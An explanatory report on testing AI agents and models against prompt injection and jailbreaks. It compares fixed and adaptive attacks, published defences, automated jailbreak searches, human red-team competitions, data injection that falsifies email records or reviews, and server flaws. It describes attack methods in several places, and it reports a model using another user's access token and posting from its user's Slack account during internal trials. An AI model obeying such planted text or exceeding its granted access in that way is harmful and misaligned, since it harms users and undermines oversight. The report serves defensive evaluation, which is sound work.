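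Known attacks can also reveal missing basic protection with few attempts. By the rule of three, about 3/*p* independent attempts give a 95% chance of exposing a weakness that attacks exploit at rate *p*. Thirty attempts are enough if attacks work 10% of the time. Unprotected agents are often much weaker than that. In the tests by He and colleagues, the five fixed attacks succeeded in an average of 47% of attempts against OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. A short scan would therefore probably reveal whether someone had forgotten to connect the mail assistant's filter to its calendar. The scan should include several kinds of attack, though, because IgnorePrev and InjecAgent alone would have missed the weakness in Qwen3.6-27B.

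Testing with known techniques can also help a company choose between configurations. Anthropic compared versions of its browser agent using an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker tried and combined techniques already known to be effective, rather than working from a fixed list of prompts. With Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks that the agent encountered succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the old safeguards, a difference small enough to be chance, and 1.4% with the new ones. Sonnet 4.5 with the new safeguards had a rate of 1.9%, so in this test adding them mattered more than choosing the stronger Opus 4.5 over Sonnet 4.5.

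Such comparisons stop being useful when almost every attack fails. The five fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B 0.52% of the time with an earlier defence called SecOPD and 0.48% with PIPETTE, so the defences looked equally good. But one of the search methods hijacked 12 of the 40 weak tasks when the model had SecOPD and two when it had PIPETTE. Test makers therefore have to keep replacing their attacks. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 figures was retired because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

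A configuration can also get a low attack success rate by making the agent less useful. Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to 15%. In another test by He and colleagues, ChatInject succeeded in 0.24% of attempts against a filter called PromptGuard. But the agent completed only 16% of the users' requests, because the filter discarded the whole text whenever it detected an attack. Testers who record only the attack success rate would count both as improvements.

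Finally, testing with known attacks can show whether an agent resists the attacks already in use. If a jailbreak is spreading on forums, the company can send that exact text to its agent 300 times. If the jailbreak never works, its success rate against that version of the agent is probably below 1%. Repeating one prompt is the right method here because people who copy the jailbreak will send the same words, though it adds little to a broad test.

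## How much more an adapting attacker achieves

Tests with known attacks measure how well an agent resists people who copy those attacks. An attacker whose copied attack fails can change it and try again, and several studies have measured how much this helps. In some, an agent that resisted every fixed attack failed in most scenarios once the attacker could learn from its responses. In others, adaptation raised the success rate by only a few percentage points. The studies also differed widely in how many tries the attackers had and how much they could see of what the target was doing, which affects who could repeat the results.

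### How an attack adapts

Suppose an attacker wants the mail assistant to forward a contract to a stranger. They open their own account with the same assistant to practise, send a planted email to that inbox, and ask the assistant to go through the mail. It summarizes the email and forwards nothing. The attacker checks how close it came, such as whether it looked for the contract, and writes several new versions of the email. They keep the versions that come closest to working and revise those.

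Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes an attack, scores the result, selects the best candidates and updates the method. A person can run the loop by hand. In a search method, a language model writes new versions of earlier attempts and a program keeps the best. In reinforcement learning, the attacking model learns from the scores. Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to swap, so the attacker needs a copy of that model. They found gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods.

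The loop works best when the score shows partial progress. If the attacker learns only whether an attack worked, all failures look alike and the search is close to guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each attempt in their search attack from 1 to 10. However, an attack can raise its score without exposing a real weakness. Against a defence called StruQ, their reinforcement learning attack did so by learning to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

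A defence tuned to known attacks is vulnerable to this loop because it reacts to features of the text that the attacker can change. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of filters trained on instructions phrased as commands. The paper's search tool found a planted text with no commands, which described the forbidden action as something colleagues had agreed was necessary. The attacker's goal was the same, but the text no longer resembled the filter's training examples. Another kind of defence gives the model a secret test task and treats failure as a sign of manipulation. The search got around this with a text that told the agent to finish its usual checks before doing what the attacker wanted.

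### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or planted instructions. For most of these, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Three change the agent's prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four are filters and two rely on information the attacker is not supposed to know. The researchers used search and human testers on eight of the defences and reinforcement learning on the other four. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, and 98% against RPO, an optimized prompt with the same purpose.

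The table gives the search results for two commercial models on simulated agent tasks. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the tasks.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
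| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template failed against GPT-5 Mini in all 80 scenarios, even without an added defence. A tester who saw only this result could have used the rule of three to claim an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate of attacks. That bound would have been right for the template, but the search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and half of those successes took 58 tries or fewer.

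Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, but their results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear. Spotlighting, which marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts, lowered the search's success rate on this model from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect that running several searches per scenario would raise the model's rates, because the outcome of a single search varies a lot, but they did not test this.

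PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by the agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%. The researchers still see some value in filters because they are easy to add and they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The finding that all 12 defences failed also depends on which defences the researchers chose. They left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because in most of the chosen scenarios planted instructions could not change that plan. Such designs suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The mail assistant, for example, cannot plan its replies before reading the mail.

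The human testers, more than 500 in all, competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know whether it had a defense. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search attacked once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

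Most of the participants' submissions failed. The defense MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent repeats the same actions. At most 2.4% of submissions against it succeeded on any model. The same competition gives a success rate of 100% when counted by scenario and a few percent when counted by submission.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

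He et al. tested seven existing defences on two small open-weight models. For each defence, they compared the most effective fixed attack with the most effective adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

The fixed attacks ran on 420 tasks and the adaptive attacks on only 40, all already known to be weak, so some of the rise between the two rates may come from the choice of tasks. Comparing each defence with the undefended model under the same attacks is more informative. The table does this for Qwen3-4B, using average success rates instead of the worst ones.

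| Defence | Five fixed attacks, 420 tasks | Six adaptive attacks, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard prevented nine in ten of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but gave no protection against the adaptive ones. Adaptation also weakened MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself on examples of attacks, but that defence still prevented more than half of the adaptive attacks.

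Nasr and colleagues found MetaSecAlign much easier to break. On a larger model with this training, a fixed template succeeded 5% of the time, while their search succeeded 96% of the time. The strength of the attacking model may explain part of the difference. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, whereas at least one of He and colleagues' search methods used a model with only 4 billion parameters. A low success rate for an adaptive attack can mean that the attacking model was weak.

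RETA, the researchers' own defence, trains the agent to check whether each planned action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. The most successful adaptive attack against it on Qwen3-4B hijacked three of the 40 tasks, or 7.5%. With so few tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 18%. Successful attacks on RETA took a median of 19 rounds, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign, though the length of a round differs between attacks.

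### Automated jailbreaks of three recent models

In the newest of these studies, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco used HackAgent to attack Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. He started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety.

HackAgent attacked the models in four ways. It put each request into six fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play. It also had a model rewrite the request once in a persuasive form. In the third attack, PAIR, a model revised a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. The fourth was a tree search that ran for three rounds, generating three new versions of each surviving prompt and keeping at most four prompts per round.

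| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% (partial) | 4.70% (partial) | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

These are rates per attempt. Counting by request narrows the gap between templates and tree search, as it did for Opus 4.8, but does not eliminate it. The fixed templates succeeded 17 times against Fable 5, and so on at most 17 requests, while tree search succeeded on 393, at least 23 times as many.

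Feedback from the target explains only part of this advantage. Just over half of tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. In the usual form of the method, the attacking model writes its first prompts before seeing any response, so those successes came from rewording the prompt and trying several versions. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite did almost as well as a full search. That rewrite almost always failed against Fable 5, where the extra versions and the feedback made more difference.

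The choice of judge had a very large effect on the reported success rates. During each attack, one model flagged apparent successes. A panel of five models from different companies then rejudged these, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five agreed. For PAIR against Opus 4.8, the panel rejected 84.5% of the flagged successes. Without the panel, the reported rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%. The panel also rejected 70% of PAIR's apparent successes against Fable 5. For tree search and persuasion on these two models, it rejected between 40% and 46%.

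On Fable 5.1, the panel rejected 28% of the successes flagged in persuasion attacks but only 6% of those flagged in tree search. The attacking model judged its own attempts in that tree search, whereas a separate model judged them for the other two targets. A low rejection rate can mean that the first judge was strict. The panel reviewed only the attacks that the first judge marked as successes, so a strict first judge may have excluded some real ones. The 8.75% rate for Fable 5.1 could therefore be too low relative to the other two rates.

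The panel's members also disagreed about what counts as harmful. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged successes, and the other four each confirmed between 58% and 67%. If Franco had required all five to agree, the combined rate for tree search and persuasion would have fallen from 5.76% to 1.37% on Opus 4.8 and from 8.19% to 4.11% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale.

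PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 request subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it. Franco calls the 4.70% success rate on Fable 5 a lower bound. A complete run would include at least the 177 successes already counted, but its success rate could be lower if Fable 5 resists the missing requests better. On Fable 5.1, the newest model, he abandoned PAIR because of its cost and did not run the fixed templates, so the study cannot show how much more an adapting attacker achieves there than one who copies templates.

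Fable 5.1 may also look weaker than it is because Franco attacked it with a newer model (Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B). He doubts that this explains the whole difference, because tree search's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not lower it. He also argues that a stronger attacker would have improved tree search too, and says that the difference there disappears among the attempts the models answered. His own figures for those attempts are 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, which weakens this argument. Attacking Fable 5 with the newer model would settle the question, but he has not done so.

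Fable 5's good result came partly from empty responses, which it returned in 44% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate against both, about 10%. Franco attributes the difference in overall rates to Fable 5 refusing more often rather than being harder to break. That distinction may not matter to a company that only wants to prevent harmful answers, but it matters if the model also returns empty responses to harmless requests, which the study did not measure.

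### What people find, and what others can then copy

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. As with the human testers above, their success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, participants succeeded in all 37.

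Participants succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, which is weak evidence that they kept finding new weaknesses. Successes would have become rarer if a model had only a few weaknesses and participants could exploit each one only once, but they could reuse an approach in new wording or in another scenario. For some models, the number of successes rose sharply soon after someone found an attack that worked widely.

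The researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attack adapted to a strong model is thus likely to work unchanged on weaker ones.

One participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In them, the participant tells the agent that it is inside a simulation controlled by the attacker's instructions. Anyone who obtained the template could use it with very few changes, which would make it a low-skill attack for them. Dziemian and colleagues have kept most of the successful attacks private, sharing them with the model developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US. They published 95 that worked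 on Qwen but on none of the commercial models.

A copied attack does not always work. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so someone who copies an attack may still need several tries.

### Adapting within a conversation

An attacker can also adapt during a single conversation, opening with harmless questions and reacting to each answer. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, which succeeded 13.11% of the time on average. When an attacking model held a conversation instead, the average success rate was 64.21%. Conversations succeeded least often against Google's small Gemma 3 1B (25.86%) and most often against Mistral Large 2 (92.78%).

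Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

In one of the five conversation strategies, the attacker splits a harmful goal into questions that look harmless on their own, then combines the answers. A filter that reads one message at a time may flag none of them. This strategy succeeded in 95% of cases against Mistral Large 2 and 26% against Gemma. The other four strategies had similar success rates on each model, so success depended much more on the model than on the strategy.

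A conversation also gives the attacker more chances to succeed than a single prompt does. If single prompts succeeded independently 13.11% of the time, an attacker would need about seven of them to match the 64% success rate of a conversation. Real attempts are not fully independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 showed, so the attacker would need more than seven. A fair test of adaptation would compare the same number of messages with and without feedback, but Chang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

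They also used Cisco's own commercial testing product, with a language model as judge, and warn that its verdicts may err in both directions. Given how many apparent successes Franco's panel rejected, the 64% may be well above what a stricter judge would report. They cite Nasr and colleagues for a similar gap between single prompts and conversations. But the search attack in that study mostly improved a planted text over many separate runs of an agent, so it provides little evidence about long conversations.

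### Who could run these attacks

In Franco's attacks, as in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, a model did all the adapting without a human expert. The model was open-weight, ran on local hardware and had been altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests. It saw only the text that the targets returned. Someone with no knowledge of jailbreaks could therefore run an adaptive attack if they could install the software, run the model and pay for access to the target.

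The cost depends on how many goals the attacker has. Franco calls the attacks cheap, but he ran out of credit during his first attempt to run PAIR on Fable 5.1, which was meant to cover thousands of requests. Someone with one request could afford a tree search, because his settings allow at most 24 prompts (3, then 9, then 12) when the search starts from a single prompt.

Most such searches would fail on these three models, but an attacker can choose the model to suit the goal. For requests about phishing and ransomware, tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 26.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and in none against Fable 5.1. For psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three, with 45.6% of attempts succeeding. An average over all requests does not show these differences, but a novice could find them by trying more than one model.

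A common objection to adaptive tests is that researchers' attackers have more access, tries and computing power than real attackers do. The studies vary widely on all three.

| Study | Attack | What the attacker could see | Tries at one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Search | The agent's output and, for filters, the filter's confidence | Up to 800 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | The target's responses, scores and the published method of the defence | 32 sessions of five tries |
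| Franco | Tree search | Text replies | Up to 24 |
| Franco | PAIR | Text replies | Up to 96 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People | The earlier conversation, the exact target action and the agent's response | About 600 on average, shared among participants |

The objection is strongest against the reinforcement learning results. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model that had no safety training, and they scored most of these attacks using the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words. Few outsiders could do this to a commercial product. The researchers say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. Their success rates against those four defences are therefore poor estimates of how often a novice would succeed.

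Their search attack is closer to what an ordinary attacker could do. It was allowed 800 tries, but most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Among the searches that succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A person could send that many messages in a day, and a program could do it much faster. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, generated the attacks.

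The search had an unusual advantage against filters because it had access to the filter's confidence score for each verdict, which the vendor of a finished product would normally keep private. But three of the four filters, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are published models, so an attacker who knows that a product uses one of them can download a copy and practise on it. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

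An attacker's ignorance of the defence helped the defender only a little in the one case where Nasr and colleagues measured its effect. Against MELON on an open-weight Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of its paper and code.

Attackers who plant instructions are limited mainly because they cannot see how the victim's assistant responds. Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than a real attacker would have, so they call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. That is reasonable given the extra access, but the rates are not an upper bound on what the best attacker would achieve, because they average over participants who ranged from beginners to experts. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes,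 so an expert with the same access could do better than the average.

An attacker can get around part of the obstacle by testing emails on their own account, watching how the mail assistant responds, and sending the victim only the final version. They would still have to guess what else is in the victim's inbox and how the victim will phrase the request. The victim's records would show only the final email, not the earlier attempts. This is one reason the unsophisticated planted text that companies have found online does not rule out that attackers are adapting.

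## What a test of the model leaves out of the deployed product

The tests described so far mostly attack a model, sometimes with one added defence. Customers use a finished product, in which the model reads from certain sources, controls certain tools and depends on safeguards, servers and access keys. All of these affect how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do.

### One model, several surfaces

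Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate results for each surface. Shade, the Gray Swan tool described earlier, was the attacker in the coding and computer-use tests. It never succeeded in coding environments, even with 200 attempts at each goal. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts at each goal, Shade reached 78.6% of its goals at least once. Safeguards lowered these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

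The gap between 0% and 78.6% may come largely from the attacker, because the two surfaces were tested with different versions of Shade. The original version had stopped succeeding in the graphical interface too, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger one for that test. Against the original version, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 0% on both surfaces. VentureBeat nevertheless describes this as the same attack in two settings and concludes that the narrow, constrained surface is the strongest.

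Later results support this. By May, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding environments, so Gray Swan also trained a stronger coding attacker against Opus 4.6 and other past models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports that, within 200 attempts, this attacker succeeded in 60.0% of coding scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 57.5% against Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking. The card has no figure for Opus 4.6, but that model's perfect score in February was probably due largely to a weak attacker.

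In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same scenarios, which makes the models easier to compare. The table gives the results with extended thinking. In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser, the safeguard is auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

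| Model and surface | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
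| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 looks weaker in the browser when measured by success rate per attempt, which was nearly seven times as high there as in coding. It looks weaker in coding when measured by the share of scenarios broken, which was 33% in coding and 9% in the browser, but the coding attacker had 20 times as many tries at each scenario.

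A model that resists attacks well on one surface can do badly on another. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, was slightly more resistant than Opus 5 in coding, where 0.45% of attempts against it succeeded. In the browser, 29.7% succeeded, about eight times the rate for Opus 5.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in the browser is large, but it was probably measured with old attacks. Professional attackers adapted the browser attacks for the May card to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on other models. The July test probably reused these attacks, because the two cards report identical results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. If so, the attacks were static, meaning they were not adapted to Opus 5, although the July card describes the attackers as adaptive. People who spent the same effort on Opus 5 itself might break more scenarios.

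### What changes from one surface to another

A coding agent receives untrusted content mostly as text, such as files and comments in a code repository. A browser agent may read a page as text or look at a screenshot of it, and software often changes the text before the model receives it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes page-reading tools that strip out invisible content. Such a tool might remove hidden text like that on the scam page Zscaler found. In that case, a test that pastes the page's full source into the prompt would overstate the danger. For agents that use screenshots, a text-only test would also miss instructions in an image.

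The actions an agent can take also vary by product. A coding agent can run commands on a developer's computer, and a browser agent can use any website where its user is logged in. The same 1% attack success rate might mean a few misleading summaries in one product and a few unwanted purchases in another.

Real attackers also get different numbers of tries. Someone who emails 200 versions of an attack to one person is likely to attract attention, but a comment on a popular code repository may reach many agents without further effort. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, because the attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times. It also chose browser scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack. The 3.70% is therefore a rate per attack encountered, and the rate per page visited would be much lower.

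Finally, a person may have to approve the action. The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ask by default before they run a command. Most automated tests have no user who could refuse, so they may count an attack as a success when an attentive user would have stopped it. They also can't show how often users approve harmful actions.

### Which safeguards a customer gets

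The Decoder points out that Opus 5's 0% result in the browser applies only with auto mode on. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, which always uses probes, even when auto mode is off. So no Cowork customer has the configuration that produced the 3.70% result. The card gives no browser result for probes alone.

A company that builds its own agent on the same model may have less protection. According to VentureBeat, the low browser rate in the Opus 4.8 card applies to Anthropic's own products, and customers who use the model through the API do not get those products' safeguards. The developer of a mail assistant built this way has to add and test any filters.

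Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. With the safeguards Anthropic used in May, attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 5 of the 129 browser scenarios. With auto mode in July, they succeeded in one. These are small numbers, but a buyer who relies on a published rate should check which safeguards were in place when it was measured and whether the product uses the same ones.

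Safeguards may also do little against an attacker who keeps trying. In computer use, probes lowered the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios broken at least once rose from seven to eight. The extra scenario broke on only one of 200 attempts, so the rise is probably chance. Still, the results show no sign that the probes protected any scenario from an attacker with 200 tries.

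### False facts instead of instructions

Most tests of indirect prompt injection plant instructions and check whether the agent follows them. Choi and colleagues describe agent data injection, in which the attacker falsifies facts that the agent trusts instead of planting instructions, and the agent carries on with the user's task.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send a contract to the address in Alice's latest email. An attacker has sent an email whose body contains text formatted like the record of a separate email from Alice, with the attacker's address in it. If the model mistakes that text for a real record, the assistant follows the user's instruction but sends the contract to the attacker.

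This can work because the assistant's software gives the model each email as a set of labelled fields, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. The mail service fills in the sender's name, but the body can contain anything the sender typed. An ordinary program applies exact rules to the punctuation and would treat the imitation as part of the body, whereas a language model has no fixed rules and may accept it as a new record even if the punctuation is slightly wrong. Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of incorrect punctuation on GPT-5.2, and the attacks succeeded between 36% and 43% of the time.

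The attack also worked on real products. On a shopping page, a planted review made three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) click "Buy Now" when they tried to open more reviews. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command because a comment appeared to come from the project's maintainer. The same three coding agents also accepted a false record of a code review and moved to merge code they had never examined.

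The shopping attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas because Atlas gives each element of a page a random label that the attacker cannot guess. The other browser agents number the elements in order, so an attacker can predict the number of the "Buy Now" button and put it in the fake review.

Choi and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 against 935 planted instructions and 108 data injections. Without an added defence, the planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. With an added defence, the planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. A tester who used only planted instructions would have concluded that the agent was nearly immune.

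Defences designed for planted instructions did little against data injections. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter, flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck uses a model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request. It allowed 94 of the data injections and referred the other 14 to a person, with the correct reason in only one case. The user did ask the agent to send Alice the contract, so the action appears to match the request. RETA, the training method of He and colleagues that did well against adaptive attacks, also checks planned actions against the user's request. Choi and colleagues did not test it, but it could miss data injections for the same reason.

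The 935 planted instructions came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, while the data injections were new, so some of the gap between 0.2% and 49.1% may reflect how familiar the attacks were. Adaptive instructions might have succeeded more often, as they did against GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The comparison therefore does not show that agents have become safe from planted instructions.

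Developing a data injection attack takes some expertise because the attacker has to know how the agent lays out its data. For software that runs on the user's computer, the attacker can read the code or watch what the program sends. The layout of a cloud service is harder to find, but Choi told The Hacker News that the team got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal theirs through jailbreaks spread over several messages. The researchers have released their benchmark and attacks, so other people can reuse them with much less work, and vendors can add them to their tests. According to The Hacker News, there were no known public reports of real attackers using the method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that it works, but Choi had not heard of any fix, released or planned.

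### Weaknesses that no prompt reveals

Attacks on the server software and access keys do not depend on how the model responds. In 2026, LiteLLM, the gateway program that many visitors to Zenity's honeypots attacked, had a flaw that a prompt test would miss.

Applications send the gateway an access key with each request, and the flaw was in the step that checks this key. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the gateway put whatever the caller supplied as a key directly into a database query. A caller without a valid key could supply part of a database command instead. That let them read and perhaps change the gateway's database, and so gain access to the keys the gateway manages. This is SQL injection, the old weakness that NIST compares with prompt injection.

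In *Security Update*, a notice from the company that makes LiteLLM, Dholakia and Jaffer write that they learned of the flaw through their bug bounty. The flaw affects LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixes it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited flaws on 8 May 2026, with 11 May as the deadline for action, according to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws.

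A scanner could send 10,000 jailbreaks through a vulnerable gateway without finding this flaw, because it would use the same valid key every time. The model might refuse them all while an intruder copied the keys. Checking the gateway's version number would reveal the flaw in seconds. The check is also more conclusive than a prompt test, because the update removes the flaw, whereas a model that has refused a jailbreak 300 times may still accept it. The update does not undo an earlier theft, so a company that ran a vulnerable version should also replace its keys.

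Prompt tests also miss the open model servers and leaked keys described earlier. A tester can find the servers by trying to connect from outside the company's network without a key, and can find leaked keys by searching public files.

Product software can also have flaws that bypass the model's judgement. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found one in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", this happened silently. The attacker still needed the user to install a malicious extension, but the model's resistance to planted instructions would not have helped, because the request appeared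 to come from the user.

Excessive permissions are harder to see, because an agent may be able to reach more than its owner intended. During internal trials of Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system and used an access token that it knew belonged to another user. Another time, it found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer where it was running and posted a message from its user's account. No attacker was involved in either case, but an attacker could have planted an instruction that got the model to use the same tokens. To find out what an attack could do, a tester should therefore look for every credential the agent can reach, as well as the tools on its official list.

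### What permissions and confirmation prevent, and what they cost

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains from fooling the model, though they don't make it harder to fool. If the mail assistant can write drafts but not send them, the 470 successful emails in the earlier example produce unwanted drafts, and a contract leaks only if a user sends one of those drafts. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer answer urgent mail while its user is away.

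A list of permitted internet addresses can look narrow and still be too broad, because it doesn't control which account at an address receives the data. Claude Cowork restricted the addresses that the agent could contact but allowed Anthropic's own API. VentureBeat describes how the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a document, placed it in a folder the agent could read, and got the agent to send confidential files out through that API.

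Choi and colleagues measured how much less useful stricter controls made their GPT-5.2 agent. The table shows how often data injection succeeded against the agent and how many ordinary tasks it completed when not under attack.

| Control | Successful data injections | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
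| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

Progent uses a policy to limit which tools the agent may use and what values it may give them, such as the recipient of a payment. It stopped an attack only when the policy covered the detail the attacker had falsified. CaMeL records where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that use information from untrusted sources in ways its policy forbids. Under a strict policy, the mail assistant might be unable to send anything to an address it had read in the body of an email, even when the user asked it to.

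Progent lowered the attack success rate by 27 percentage points and the task completion rate by only five. Moving from Progent to strict CaMeL lowered attack success by the remaining 22 points, to zero, but also lowered task completion by another 45. Few customers would accept that loss in a general assistant, though it might be acceptable for an agent with one narrow job. The zero also comes from only 108 attacks, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%.

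Filters and classifiers also sometimes block harmless content. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in real use became 15 times rarer. In tests on three models, attacks succeeded against each model in two more of the 389 scenarios than with the old safeguards. Anthropic also accepted a higher attack success rate for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7 in coding with safeguards (2.09% of attempts instead of 0.43%), and says the newer model better balances resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

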